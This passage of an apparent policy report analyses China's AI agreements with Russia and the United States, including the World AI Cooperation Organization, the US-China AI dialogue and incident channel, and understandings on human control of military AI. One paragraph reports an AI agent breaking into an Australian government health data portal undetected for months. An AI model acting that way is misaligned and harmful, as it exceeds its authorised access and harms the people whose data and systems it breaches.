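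Cooperation on open source has also moved slowly. The presidents promised it in 2024. In 2026 they agreed to "explore" a software cooperation mechanism, and in October the prime ministers encouraged companies and developers to build open-source projects together. The prime ministers also resolved to resume the two countries' innovation dialogue as soon as possible, so at least one existing forum had lapsed.

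AI is a small part of the relationship between China and Russia. China Daily's *China, Russia eye ties in AI, other frontier sectors* (2026) put AI in the headline of its report on the St Petersburg meeting, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of key areas, which the newspaper quotes, begins with trade and investment and does not include AI. Trade between the two countries exceeded $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026. PISM's *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), a Polish study of the leaders' statements from 2022 to 2025, found that relations had intensified since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but also found discrepancies in the documents and in what the two countries then did. It is reasonable to be cautious about their AI statements too, because the agreed wording has grown faster than the visible results.

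### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Russia took its clearest step on 16 July 2026, the day before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai, when 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China and Digital Development Minister Maksut Shadaev for Russia, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026). Two months earlier, Russia had only "welcomed" the initiative, wording that did not oblige it to join.

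The founding agreement is a different kind of text from the joint statements. Governments normally create an intergovernmental organisation by treaty, and members take on obligations under its rules once the treaty is in force for them. Many treaties require ratification as well as signature before that happens.

The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and will promote international cooperation and global governance in AI, according to Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026). Its members are to follow the aims of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but the organisation is independent of the UN. China's 2023 Initiative had left open whether it would be a UN body.

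The new organisation is somewhat at odds with the "central role" for the UN that China and Russia supported in 2025. They can argue that it will help the UN by working on development and practical cooperation. A sceptic would answer that a separate body in Shanghai gives its host more influence than a UN agency would, whatever its founders promise about the Charter. Much will depend on the powers and budget its members give it. Zhang Hanhui, China's ambassador to Russia, wrote in the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that the organisation had turned China's idea of responsible AI into an international mechanism. He also stressed that it was created on China's initiative, which suggests that China wants credit for the organisation as well as cooperation through it.

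Xinhua's report names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia as founders alongside China and Russia, but does not list all 29. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Neither account names France, the United Kingdom or the United States, so they probably stayed out, though only the full official list of signatories could settle this.

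## What has China agreed on AI with the United Kingdom, the United States and other partners?

China and the United States have reached several understandings on AI since 2024. Unlike the approach taken in the French and Russian texts, the two governments published separate accounts after each meeting. Readers therefore have to compare the two versions to work out what was agreed, and sometimes only one version exists.

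### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi decided to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint text. It came eight days after China's declaration with France and two days before its statement with Russia. The delegations discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 央视新闻's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a feature by China's state broadcaster. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a meeting that focused on military uses and had mismatched delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

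The presidents made more progress when they met in Lima that November. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government reported this in its own account. The part about military AI closely follows the sentence on that subject in China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

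The nuclear half of the understanding was closer to what the United States had asked for. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials had urged China to match it. China probably gave up little by agreeing, since there was no sign that it planned to let software launch a nuclear weapon. The understanding covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not AI systems that warn of an incoming attack or recommend a response to the person who decides.

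### How the talks restarted

Donald Trump, who succeeded Biden in January 2025, visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, farm purchases of at least $17 billion a year, two new boards for trade and investment, and the return of American poultry to the Chinese market. It does not mention AI, but on 19 May Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said Trump and Xi Jinping had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to open government talks.

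The White House fact sheet in May did not mention AI, but later events supported the Chinese account that the subject had come up. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington, in the first such dialogue under Trump. The White House may have left AI out because it was advertising benefits to American workers and farmers.

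The September meeting was part of the trade negotiations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks took place through a different channel.

The trade negotiators meet often and have their presidents' attention, which the Geneva delegations seem to have lacked. But using the trade channel means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt talks about dangerous models. It also makes it harder to tell who is responsible on the Chinese side. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new Dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, spokesperson Mao Ning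 suggested asking the Chinese department in charge, which implies that her own ministry was not running the Dialogue.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government published its own account of the results. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists AI as the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House's account is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The news report *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both AI passages, which match almost sentence for sentence.

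| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents" |

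Officials must have worked from a common draft. The two governments have therefore agreed to talk, named a rough date and promised to set up a channel. Neither version commits them to limit any system, test any model or notify each other of any particular event. Neither version mentions chips, although China had objected to "unilateral coercive measures" in its 2024 statement with Russia.

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. On 29 September, Trump signed an order requiring the US government to use his term.

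China has not adopted the term "SI". Its list of results and its spokespeople's later statements refer only to "AI". Perhaps Xi said something polite that the White House took for agreement. Either way, China's practice is better evidence of its position than an American summary of a conversation. The difference in terms does little harm while both sides mean the same technology, but it would matter in a more detailed agreement. Read literally, "SI incident" would exclude accidents with ordinary chatbots or targeting programs, which are the systems that exist in large numbers.

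### The incident channel

The channel is the most practical measure the two countries have agreed on AI. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to the Reuters story *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the Dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command". Testing goes well beyond the September wording, but its inclusion was an American official's expectation, not part of an agreed agenda.

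A case from 2026 illustrates what the channel would have to handle. In June an AI agent belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government health data portal. By the Chinese broadcaster's account, OpenAI noticed only in August and informed Australia by email on 10 September. If the portal had been Chinese, a hotline between governments would have been useless for most of that time. The American government could not have warned Beijing until OpenAI had detected the incident and reported it to Washington, and officials there had decided it was serious enough to pass on.

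None of those steps is public. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told the Chinese broadcaster that he understood it had begun operating, but in November Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish it.

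The channel is less developed than the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, though people on both sides have compared the two. The American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that specified the equipment and the cable route, and the line opened about two months later. Their problem was also easier, because both knew what a nuclear launch was, while China and the United States have not yet published a definition of an AI incident.

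### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Over the next two days, American officials described the result in three ways.

Trump first told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that suppressed the technology. Back in Washington on 20 November, he said he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, the Russian state agency Sputnik reported. This sounds like a much larger undertaking than the undefined guardrails he had described to NBC.

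Bessent gave the third and most specific description, also on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he narrowed this to "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, while the second might cover only the order that began the campaign.

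Even the broader version requires less than it seems to. In September, CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer's further check stopped the operation just in time. If the boarding had gone ahead, the United States would still have followed Bessent's rule, because humans would have been involved throughout. Requiring that a person be "involved" does not ensure that anyone will question the report, as the officer did.

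If China accepts Bessent's account, the understanding goes well beyond the nuclear decisions covered in Lima. But all three descriptions are American, and without a matching Chinese statement they should be treated as one side's account. According to Sputnik, Xi had told Trump in September that humans must keep control of AI, so he would not object to the general idea, but he might object to a rule covering all military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

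It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the Dialogue, so the two governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the exchange. That would fit both the American wording, "by November", and the Chinese wording, "in November", but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting where specialists compared testing methods. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

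Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but insisted that the rivalry would not affect the military understanding. According to Brookings, the questions that the two governments need to settle include how the talks relate to chip controls, how to approach open-source models and what access China should have to American models.

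### Has China moved away from the United Nations?

At the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing on 28 September, a reporter suggested that a two-country mechanism was closer to the model the United States favours. The reporter asked whether it marked a shift in China's position and whether it could provide a sufficient framework for governing AI globally. The question was fair, because the United States had told the UN Security Council a year earlier that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

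Guo replied that China had always held that the UN should be the "main channel", according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, and called such talks a path towards AI for good and part of a constructive relationship between the two countries. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports the same answer. Guo did not say whether the Dialogue would be sufficient, though calling the UN the main channel implies that it would not.

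His answer is reasonably convincing. A main channel doesn't rule out others, and China had already made bilateral agreements on AI with France and Russia. Some of the Dialogue's work also suits two governments better than 193, because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese and a warning about a runaway model has to reach the other government quickly.

Guo did not address the fact that neither version of the September item mentions the UN. China's 2024 texts with France and Russia both refer to UN work on AI, and its 2025 statement with Russia supports a "central role" for the UN. China either did not ask for such a reference in September or did not insist on one. It had also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN two months earlier, which suggests that it does value the UN's role but is willing to work outside it.

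If China and the United States used the Dialogue to write safety rules together, as Trump claims they will, other governments would face standards they had no part in drafting, which China has long complained about. Asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive" circles, according to China News Service. A two-country rulebook might be such a circle, but a channel for exchanging views and warnings is not, because it takes nothing away from other countries.

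### Britain and other partners

The United Kingdom and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, but it creates no duties specifically between them. Any bilateral commitment on AI is most likely to be in the outcomes of their Economic and Financial Dialogue in January 2025 or of the British prime minister's visit to Beijing in January 2026.

After visiting France in May 2024, Xi went on to Serbia and Hungary and issued joint statements with both. These are natural to compare with the French declaration because China negotiated all three for the same trip. A government can buy Chinese AI systems or open a joint laboratory without taking a view on who should write the rules for AI. Only the full texts can therefore settle whether Serbia and Hungary endorsed Chinese positions on AI governance or merely agreed to trade and research. The same question arises with Brazil and with China's Asian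 neighbours.
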